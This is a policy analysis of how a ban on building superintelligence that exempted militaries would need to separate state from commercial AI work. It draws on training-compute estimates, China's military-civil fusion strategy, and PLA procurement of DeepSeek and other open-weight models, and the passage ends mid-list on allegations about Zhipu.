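# Military-Civil Fusion and the Line Between State and Commercial Frontier AI

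## What a ban that exempts militaries would have to separate

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, analyse images and documents, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China build them, and both countries' armed forces use these companies' products. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) has signed up companies to run their models on its secret networks. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy from Chinese commercial laboratories under military-civil fusion, a state strategy that joins the civilian and defence economies so that technology, people and money move between them.

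Many of the developers say they want to build superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and legislators want to forbid it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would allow "no person or entity" to develop or deploy it. The bill's definition is broad enough to cover a system that only matches human performance across many kinds of task. A government that fears a rival's army might prefer a narrower law that forbids companies to build superintelligence but exempts the armed forces.

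Suppose a country bans the building of superintelligence but exempts its military. A frontier developer cancels a planned training run. A month later, the defence ministry orders the same model from the same company, to be trained by the company's engineers in the same data centre. If the company may accept the order, the law forbids building superintelligence only when there is no military customer. If it may not, the ministry can make little use of its exemption, because companies employ the engineers and own most of the machines. The law's effect depends on which step it prohibits: the original training, the later adaptation, the use of the finished model, or the possession of a copy. These steps differ enormously in cost.

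### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and let a training procedure adjust them. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This stage, called pre-training, covers trillions of fragments and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

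Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) supplies the figures for a rough calculation. The larger of the two models it describes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of one), and the company pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight per token:

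6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The rule leaves out some of the model's internal computation and all later training, so the estimate is accurate only to the order of magnitude. That is enough to compare it with legal thresholds, which typically differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Companies own most of the machines that can do this. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on some 500 systems and found that companies' share of the total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The largest system in their data as of March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, and its hardware had cost about $7 billion. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity and rests on public sources, so a secret military cluster would be missing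 from it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but warn that this may change once governments see what is at stake.

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by further training, usually with far less computation than the original training. A developer may train the model on worked examples from one field, or let it attempt tasks and reward the outputs that succeed. DeepSeek did both. It trained separate specialist versions of its base model for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. An army can fine-tune a model on its own manuals or intelligence reports in much the same way.

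More fine-tuning can improve a model substantially. In July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, its smaller model, with the same architecture but more fine-tuning. DeepLearning.AI reported in *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* that the new version outperformed V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many weights, on independent tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes recent progress increasingly to work after pre-training and to extra computation when models are used.

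Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token, or about 10¹¹ FLOP for V4-Pro. By these rules of thumb, the pre-training run took as much arithmetic as generating about 100 trillion tokens, which is why a single working copy can run on so few chips. Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a cloud provider's documentation page, gives a command that spreads the model over eight Nvidia B200 chips. Smaller models need less hardware. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite a PLA research laboratory that in May 2025 requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling work with a DeepSeek model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000. A military unit can start with very few chips, although a service with millions of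 users needs many more, and so do "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer.

An H100 chip can help train a new model one day and run an existing one the next, and the difference is hard to see from outside the building. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, so they can establish which are training new models and which are running existing ones.

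### Weights that anyone can copy, and networks that few can enter

A training run produces a set of files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took up 865 gigabytes on its release in April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), and the August version takes up 893 (Willison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). Either version fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit connection could move the April version in about two hours. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, says that whoever obtains a copy of a model can reuse it, fine-tune it or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost". The recipient did not train the model, so a law that forbids only training would not cover them.

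Developers handle this in opposite ways. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers under their control and sell access, which lets them monitor traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. The main threat to this arrangement is theft of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

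An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that anyone can run and modify it without a contract. DeepSeek offers V4-Pro on a public download page, with commands to run it, under the MIT licence, which does not bar military use. A hosting site can remove its copy, but nobody can recall the copies that others have already made, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. An army can therefore use an open model without the supplier's consent if it accepts a lag behind the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that lag at less than a year, and DeepSeek estimated it at three to six months for V4-Pro on reasoning tasks.

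An army needs the model on a classified network for its most sensitive work. Such a network holds secret material and has no ordinary connection to the public internet, so an analyst there cannot use a company's public website, and the model has to run on approved machines inside the network. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level", a security classification under its Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

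In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on networks at both levels. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC the department had deliberately signed both open-source and proprietary providers. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed published procurement documents in which the PLA also requested systems built on commercial models, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models. The documents are much better evidence of what units requested than of what they received.

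### An exemption for use and an exemption for development

A military exemption can grant either of two freedoms, and which one it grants determines whether the exemption affects superintelligence.

An exemption for use lets the armed forces use a model in ways the law restricts for everyone else, but anyone may lawfully build the model. Suppose a law requires human review whenever an AI system identifies a person on camera, and exempts the army. A developer can train one model and sell it to both a bank and the army, and only the bank has to follow the rule. The army gets no capability that a civilian buyer could not also have. Under a general ban on building superintelligence, an exemption for use would not give the army access to such a system, because nobody could lawfully build one.

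An exemption for development, like the one in the imagined law about the cancelled training run, lets the armed forces create models that others may not. A legislature that grants it has to decide who may do the work. If it required government employees to train the model on government machines, the state would have to acquire data centres on the scale of Colossus and hire people whom the companies now employ. If it extended the exemption to contractors, a company could lawfully train a model for the military that it may not train for itself. The statute would then also need rules for the finished weights, which fit on a single drive. These would have to cover whether the company may keep a copy, whether its engineers may use the model to write code for civilian products, and whether the ministry may license it to others once the war or emergency is over.

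Fine-tuning is hard to classify as either use or development, because an army that buys a lawful model and trains it further on its own data has both adapted a product and made a new model. An exemption for use is enough unless the new model meets the law's definition of superintelligence. In that case, the army has developed a forbidden system and needs an exemption for development. The company that trained the base model has broken no rule, although it may have supplied nearly all of the computation.

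### Actor, purpose and activity

Whichever freedom a legislature wants to grant, it still has to choose the terms in which to write the rule.

An AI ban that draws the line by actor would forbid a company to carry out a training run but permit a ministry to carry out the identical one. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, since a private American who develops one commits a crime while the US government maintains an arsenal. Sanders's Senate office likens its own bill's penalty for trying to evade the ban, up to 20 years in prison, to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

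A line drawn by purpose permits or bans a system according to what it is for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes such a line. It restricts AI development generally but explicitly exempts safe, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. The same company could therefore pursue one project and have to abandon another. A military exemption also draws the line by purpose if it covers any system built for defence, whoever builds it.

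A line drawn by activity restricts a technical act regardless of who performs it or why. The central rule of the same draft is of this type. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone, for companies and governments alike. The rule would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V4-Pro, at roughly 10²⁵, exceeds the limit about tenfold. Running existing models would remain legal, but nobody could keep a cluster of chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, so the PLA laboratory's request would have been exactly at the limit. A state that wanted to exempt its military from such a rule would have to add a clause about actors or purposes, because the amount of compute used doesn't show who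 ordered the training.

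## China's military-civil fusion strategy and the firms that supply its army

A ban that depends on who the actor is needs a recognisable boundary between companies and the armed forces. Chinese leaders have spent almost half a century trying to open up that boundary, because the state-owned conglomerates that make China's weapons were inefficient and had little contact with the commercial economy. Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the latest and most ambitious of these efforts. Weinstein (2021), then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described it to a US congressional commission as "a holistic approach to national development", so it covers much more than buying weapons.

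### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

Military-civil fusion grew out of civil-military integration, a strategy that Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978. Deng's strategy encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian products and dual-use ones, which have both civilian and military uses. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), he wanted to boost the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient.

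Bringing civilian companies into military work proved harder. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes decades of uneven results. In the 1990s and 2000s, civilian firms struggled to find the capital or build the skills for defence work. Senior officers kept buying from the conglomerates they knew, sometimes because of graft, even when a private company may have had something better.

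Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" (MCF) in 2007, and his officials studied how other countries combined their military and civilian resources. Xi Jinping raised MCF to a national strategy, apparently in March 2015, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat. The 2016 five-year plan gave MCF its own subsection and named the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In 2017 the Communist Party created a Central MCF Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and every province then set up its own commission and office.

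Deng's policy mainly moved capacity out of the defence sector. Xi's also tries to bring technology from civilian companies and universities into the army, which is known as "spin-on". Much of the inspiration is American. Chinese scholars also use the term military-civil fusion for the United States, and CNAS reports that Chinese leaders and experts think the United States has the highest level of fusion of any country. The PLA has run competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, including one that applied machine reading to military intelligence. It also set up a small group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology for military use, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon Valley.

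### How the state brings companies in

The army now advertises some of its contracts, which is the reform that companies notice most. Since 2015 the authorities have built public platforms where firms can bid for tenders. In mid-2016 Beijing also published a list of sectors it encouraged private firms to take part in, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* (2025). McFaul and colleagues note that a small public contract may lead to invitation-only or sole-source work, which can pay better than sales in crowded civilian markets, and that registered military suppliers get government subsidies and a better reputation.

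The second inducement is money, though the amounts are hard to determine. CNAS counted more than 35 funds dedicated to MCF-related firms that had opened since 2015, with expected total funding of over $68.5 billion. Some of the funds may never have spent what they raised, or may have claimed more than they raised. Others may have passed the money back to the state-owned arms industry, which would defeat the purpose. The expected total is therefore a poor guide to how much private companies received.

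Chinese AI companies also receive state support that is not labelled as military. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of China's industrial policy for AI, lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised computing and state-backed laboratories. It attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology firms, which the state makes more competitive. When such a firm later wins an army contract, nobody can say how much of the civilian subsidy supported military work.

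Licensing rules, however, limit which private companies can supply the military. Companies need a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate to develop or produce advanced weapons systems, and only about 1,000 private enterprises held one in 2016. Other kinds of military work do not require this certificate, so the number understates participation, but suppliers must also meet secrecy requirements. At the time of the CNAS brief, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the licences needed to take part fully. This excluded many of China's leading technology companies unless officials made an exception. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty.

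These licences are the closest the Chinese system comes to separating military suppliers from other companies. They control who may build weapons for the state, and they protect secrets and incumbent suppliers. A company does not need one to train a large general-purpose model and sell it to the public, even if an army might later find the model useful.

### A strategy that lost its name

Chinese officials now rarely use the term "military-civil fusion" in public. Xi seems to have last mentioned it in 2019, the year it last appeared in the government's annual work report. The outlines of the 14th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2021, and the 15th, published on 13 March 2026, both left it out.

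*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* argues that Beijing hid the strategy because it had become damaging to mention. American officials cited MCF when they restricted visas for Chinese students and researchers in May 2020 and investment in Chinese companies that November. Both measures came after Xi's last known use of the term, so they cannot explain why he stopped using it, although American officials were already attacking MCF in speeches in 2019. The evidence that the work continued is stronger than the evidence for why Beijing hid it. The Party's charter still listed MCF among its strategies after a 2022 revision, and Shandong province's MCF commission was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's 2021 five-year plan mentioned a forthcoming provincial MCF plan, which the province never published. A Qingdao laboratory that the PLA Navy's submarine academy had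 helped found dropped "MCF" from its name but continued its work on undersea warfare.

The article also infers that an unpublished national MCF plan almost certainly exists. The inference is plausible but rests on the Guangdong appendix. McFaul and colleagues say only that the reasons for the term's decline are unclear, while Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

The new plan supports them on the goals. Chapter 56, in an English translation by Euclera, is about consolidating "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi used almost the same phrase in his report to the Party congress of October 2017, when MCF was still an official slogan. The chapter calls for joint military and civilian planning, compatible technical standards and infrastructure that meets defence requirements. It also promises to improve "the channel for military adoption of frontier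 science and technology achievements" from the civilian side. The chapter does not limit which civilian technologies the army may adopt.

Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, translates the same passage as referring to "green channels", or fast-track procedures, and identifies them as new to Xi's five-year plans. He concludes that the government has probably not removed the ordinary obstacles to civilian participation, because it has promoted that participation for years and now needs exceptional procedures to speed it up.

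### What the law lets the state demand

Senior American officials have described MCF as compulsory. In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China must share their technologies with the army "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made a similar claim three months later. CNAS looked for such a law and did not find one. China's legislature put a statute to promote MCF on its agenda as early as March 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but had made little progress by 2020. Chinese experts complained that MCF lacked an adequate legal basis.

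What China does have is a set of broad duties in its security laws:

- Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it.
- Article 9 of the National Defense Law, in its original text of 1997, promises rewards for contributions to national defence and legal consequences for anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations". The legislature has since revised the law.
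- Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 gives citizens, companies and other organisations a duty to safeguard national security.

Foreign critics quote Article 7 most, but it concerns intelligence work. An agency could more naturally cite it to demand a company's user records than to make the company design a targeting system. The other two articles are broader, and neither specifies what a software company must do for the army, or when. CNAS concludes that officials could plausibly stretch such clauses to force companies to help with defence technology, but that the laws do not create a working system of compulsory participation or technology transfer.

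Sources disagree about how much this matters in practice. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* assumes that the strategy requires companies, research organisations and individuals in China to support military development. CNAS thinks Beijing relies more on incentives than on coercion, though it accepts that the party-state could take a technology from a company without citing any law. A Chinese company is far less able than an American one to fight such a demand in court or in the press.

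CNAS gives examples of companies resisting the state. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then delivered it as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. Both cases involved a civilian regulator seeking commercially valuable records, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond if the army badly wanted something. CNAS also wrote in January 2021 that the Party was tightening its control over technology companies, through party committees inside them and finance that depended on serving Party goals.

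CNAS also doubts coercion because it does not work well for building weapons. A modern weapons system contains tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and an army cannot get those suppliers to work together by seizing inventions one at a time. This argument is convincing for fighter aircraft but less so for a trained AI model, which an army could seize as a set of files and run without the company's help, though it would still need willing engineers to train the next one.

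Some companies set limits of their own. In October 2022 the Chinese robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other firms in pledging not to weaponise their machines and to review what customers intended to do with them. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) opens with that pledge. Because the limit depends on the buyer's purpose, it is hard for the seller to enforce once the product is on general sale. Unitree's consumer robot dogs are available on Amazon, where the company has little chance to question the buyer.

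### Who wins the army's AI contracts

The best public evidence on which organisations supply the PLA comes from its own contract award notices. McFaul and colleagues assembled 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found candidates by keyword, had an OpenAI model classify each one, and checked by hand wherever the two methods disagreed. A contract counted if it supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. The results therefore cover a wide range of military software and hardware, including language models, drones, virtual-reality platforms, data-processing systems and smart manufacturing.

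In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is small next to China's yearly military spending of several hundred billion dollars. It is also less than a tenth of the roughly $7 billion spent on hardware for xAI's Colossus, so these contracts could not have paid for a leading training cluster. They look like purchases of applications. However, the data exclude classified contracts, which would include those for any secret programme to train a frontier model.

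The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parents where the ownership was publicly known. They sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. The amounts below cover only contracts with a published value, and the number of state-owned enterprises is 338 minus the other two groups.

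| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors make up almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money in the table. The largest suppliers are long-established. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, together won 114. Of the fifteen organisations with the most awards, eleven were state-owned enterprises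 or research institutions with defence ties.

Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, against 63% for state-owned enterprises, which is at odds with the usual picture of a market closed to outsiders. But each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders, so firms that lost badly are missing and the true success rates are lower. The comparison also does not cover contracts that the PLA never opened to competition.

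The labels "civilian" and "military" fit individual suppliers poorly. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech-recognition company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The new owners, however, were iFlytek executives. The study classes iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it does not report a state owner, but that label does not mean a company is independent of the government. Many other companies in the group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, according to the study.

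JOUAV, a drone maker listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, won 12 contracts and says it has sold products to customers in 40 countries. Sichuan Tengden comes closest to what the planners intended. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

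Universities win contracts too. Tsinghua University, which trains many of China's AI researchers, won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms map their surroundings, although a well-known Australian database of Chinese universities rated its defence links "low risk". A law that permitted military AI development but banned civilian development would have to specify whether a laboratory at such a university counts as military or civilian, even though the same researchers may work on similar methods for both purposes.

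The study cannot settle whether MCF caused any of this. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting the strategy. But those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies generally, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether Beijing's policy produced the pattern. The study also covers too short a period to show a long-term trend. The number of notices from May to December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their total value rose by 12.5%.

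### What the army asks for

Award notices identify the winner but often describe the product only briefly. Requests for proposals, which the PLA publishes earlier to attract bids, are more revealing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and concentrates on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

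Many of the army's requests were for tools to help it make decisions. Some were for systems that collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension abroad. Others were for combat systems that automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA sees such tools as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The army also made numerous requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, and others for tools to generate and detect deepfakes, recognise people by their gait and recover deleted data.

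None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the PLA described sensitive needs, and think it was probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional arms industry. The PLA would have less reason to publish its needs if it already worked closely with those vendors.

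The evidence is limited, even as a record of what units wanted. The researchers did not count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study does not show which capability the PLA wants most. The documents have also disappeared from the internet, and CSET does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation.

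Most of these tasks do not require the army to train a frontier model. It can buy or download a general model and pay a contractor to connect it to maps, sensors and databases. An exemption for use would therefore cover nearly all of these tasks. A military might still resist a ban on more capable models, because better general models would improve many of these systems at once.

### How well fusion works

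Analysts disagree about whether MCF turns civilian technology into military power or is a slogan for something China has long failed to do. A 2021 CNAS brief, the sceptics' best-known case, called fusion "primarily aspirational". On this account, the leadership talked about fusion so much because it was going badly. The brief cited Chinese experts' estimate that only 2% of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. State conglomerates still had their monopolies, and private firms could usually earn more from civilian customers.

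Later writers give the strategy more credit. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that MCF was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to catch up with and surpass the United States, and might be especially important in new fields such as AI. This is compatible with the CNAS brief she had co-written two years earlier, because a badly executed policy can still matter in the few fields where civilian companies lead. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a study from Marine Corps University Press, goes further and credits the strategy with accelerating the PLA's modernisation. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that private firms were at last becoming important in defence procurement, though red tape, corruption and American sanctions still held them back.

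The two figures can both be true because they measure different groups. The 2% estimate is a share of all private high-tech firms, most of which have no reason to work for an army, while CSET's three-quarters is a share of the organisations that repeatedly won AI contracts. China's technology sector is so large that a few hundred small companies are enough to change the army's list of suppliers while remaining a small share of the sector. CSET's data are also newer, and they cover AI, where the state conglomerates began with fewer advantages than they have in missiles or ships. The findings cannot be extended to the whole arms industry, where McFaul and colleagues say the conglomerates remain protected, especially in major weapons.

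According to Tang, the army's own newspaper reported in 2019 that civilian firms' participation was slow or had stalled in some regions, and the authorities were still trying to simplify supplier certification in 2025. He nevertheless expects a significant leap in military capability if Beijing carries out the new plan more fully than earlier ones, and he cites recent regulations and purges of senior officers as signs that it may.

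The sceptics are probably right that most Chinese technology companies do little for the PLA. But the obstacles they describe are paperwork, protected incumbents and better-paid civilian work. The government is trying to overcome all of these, and none is a rule that stops the military from using a frontier developer's models. If China agreed to a ban that bound its companies but exempted the PLA, it would have to create a separation between the two that it has been trying to remove since 1978.

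## Chinese frontier models and American chips in the People's Liberation Army

The PLA can use a Chinese company's AI model without buying anything from that company. DeepSeek publishes its model weights. A small contractor downloads them, builds them into a military system, and sells the system to the PLA, and DeepSeek may never learn of the sale.

### From a public download to a military system

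Engineers call the contractor between the model's developer and the army an integrator. It copies the model's weights onto servers inside the army's network and connects the model to the unit's documents, maps or sensors. When an officer types a question, the software finds the relevant records and passes both to the model. The integrator may also fine-tune the model on military texts, and it can do all of this without the developer's help.

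One such product is Tianji, which the Chinese company DataExa launched in 2023. Chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that Tianji answers military questions, plans combat missions, allocates forces and compiles intelligence. Customers can choose versions with 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, and can run several models side by side, including DeepSeek's. The 130-billion-parameter version appears to need only six of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips.

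The best public evidence of how common this route has become comes from *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Cheung and Lau searched the PLA's procurement platform and found dozens of documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build them. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms adapt faster than state-owned ones, which is plausible and fits the wider supplier data, in which companies outside the state sector win many small AI contracts.

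Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company in northern China, won one of the largest contracts. It is eligible for classified work and builds its servers mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its contracts with the PLA and other defence customers are worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars). They cover hardware that can run a model, and the PLA pays nothing for the model itself.

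The few dozen notices found over six months are a very small part of what the PLA buys, since the platform carries around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders that year involving DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of how the PLA buys language models. CSET does not appear to have published it by early December, so nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable count.

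### What units want the models to do

The individual requests are more informative than the totals. McFaul and Bresnick describe several, and two committees of the US House of Representatives cited more in November 2026. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, summarises the committees' findings. It gives dates without a year for the last three notices below, and the year is probably 2026.

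| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
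| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| 2 July | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

A cyber range is a closed network on which personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. The Anhui unit wanted its range to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice of 10 July contains the same two phrases. It may concern a second range or a later stage of the same project, so the two cannot safely be counted as separate purchases.

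McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster", and another for a DeepSeek model to support propaganda and "psychological attack". These systems would be closer to combat than most of the tasks in the table. However, neither a request nor an award proves that anyone delivered a working system, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

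The May request is especially relevant to a ban. It listed models from four competing developers for the same project, so if one developer had somehow refused, the unit could have continued with the other three. Because the network had no internet connection, none of the developers could have monitored what the unit did or cut off its access.

Chinese military researchers disagree about how well the models work. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and speed does not show that the assessments were good. Cheung and Lau found some experts in Chinese defence journals reporting unstable or overly aggressive target assignments, and tests with samples too small to support firm conclusions.

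Some of these papers also contain basic errors. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, experts at an army academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and recommended V3 as a more compact alternative. But the full versions of both models have the same number of weights, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model. Enthusiasm in such papers is therefore weak evidence that a weapon works.

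State arms makers use the models too. In February 2025 the conglomerate Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. A committee director at a state-owned institute that designs fighter aircraft said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

### Whether DeepSeek and Zhipu are helping

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The statement, as Reuters quoted it, included no evidence. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to questions about military use, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about Qwen.

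Procurement notices cannot establish that a developer is willing to have the PLA use its models, because a unit can request DeepSeek's model and a contractor can supply it even if everyone at DeepSeek objects. A PLA unit can use the same Chinese models as American companies, on the same terms. In the House investigation, Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

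DeepSeek's choice of licence is slightly better evidence about its attitude. The licence for the weights of its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such clause. It may simply have wanted a licence that programmers already knew. The old clause would have had little effect anyway, since DeepSeek would have had to enforce it against its own country's army.

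To show that DeepSeek willingly supports the PLA, American officials would need evidence that it did more than release its models for download, such as a contract, engineers sent to help a unit, or a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained on military data. The State Department may have classified evidence of this kind. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that DeepSeek released its models on terms that let the PLA use them and has not publicly objected.

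The allegation of direct contact against Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, appears in the report that the House committees' Republican chairmen released on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an investigation mainly into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The version of the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a short annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex.

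The committees make three kinds of claim about Zhipu, and the evidence for each is different:

- They cite a procurement notice from October 2024 in which a military buyer asked for GLM models. This documents demand for Zhipu's product.
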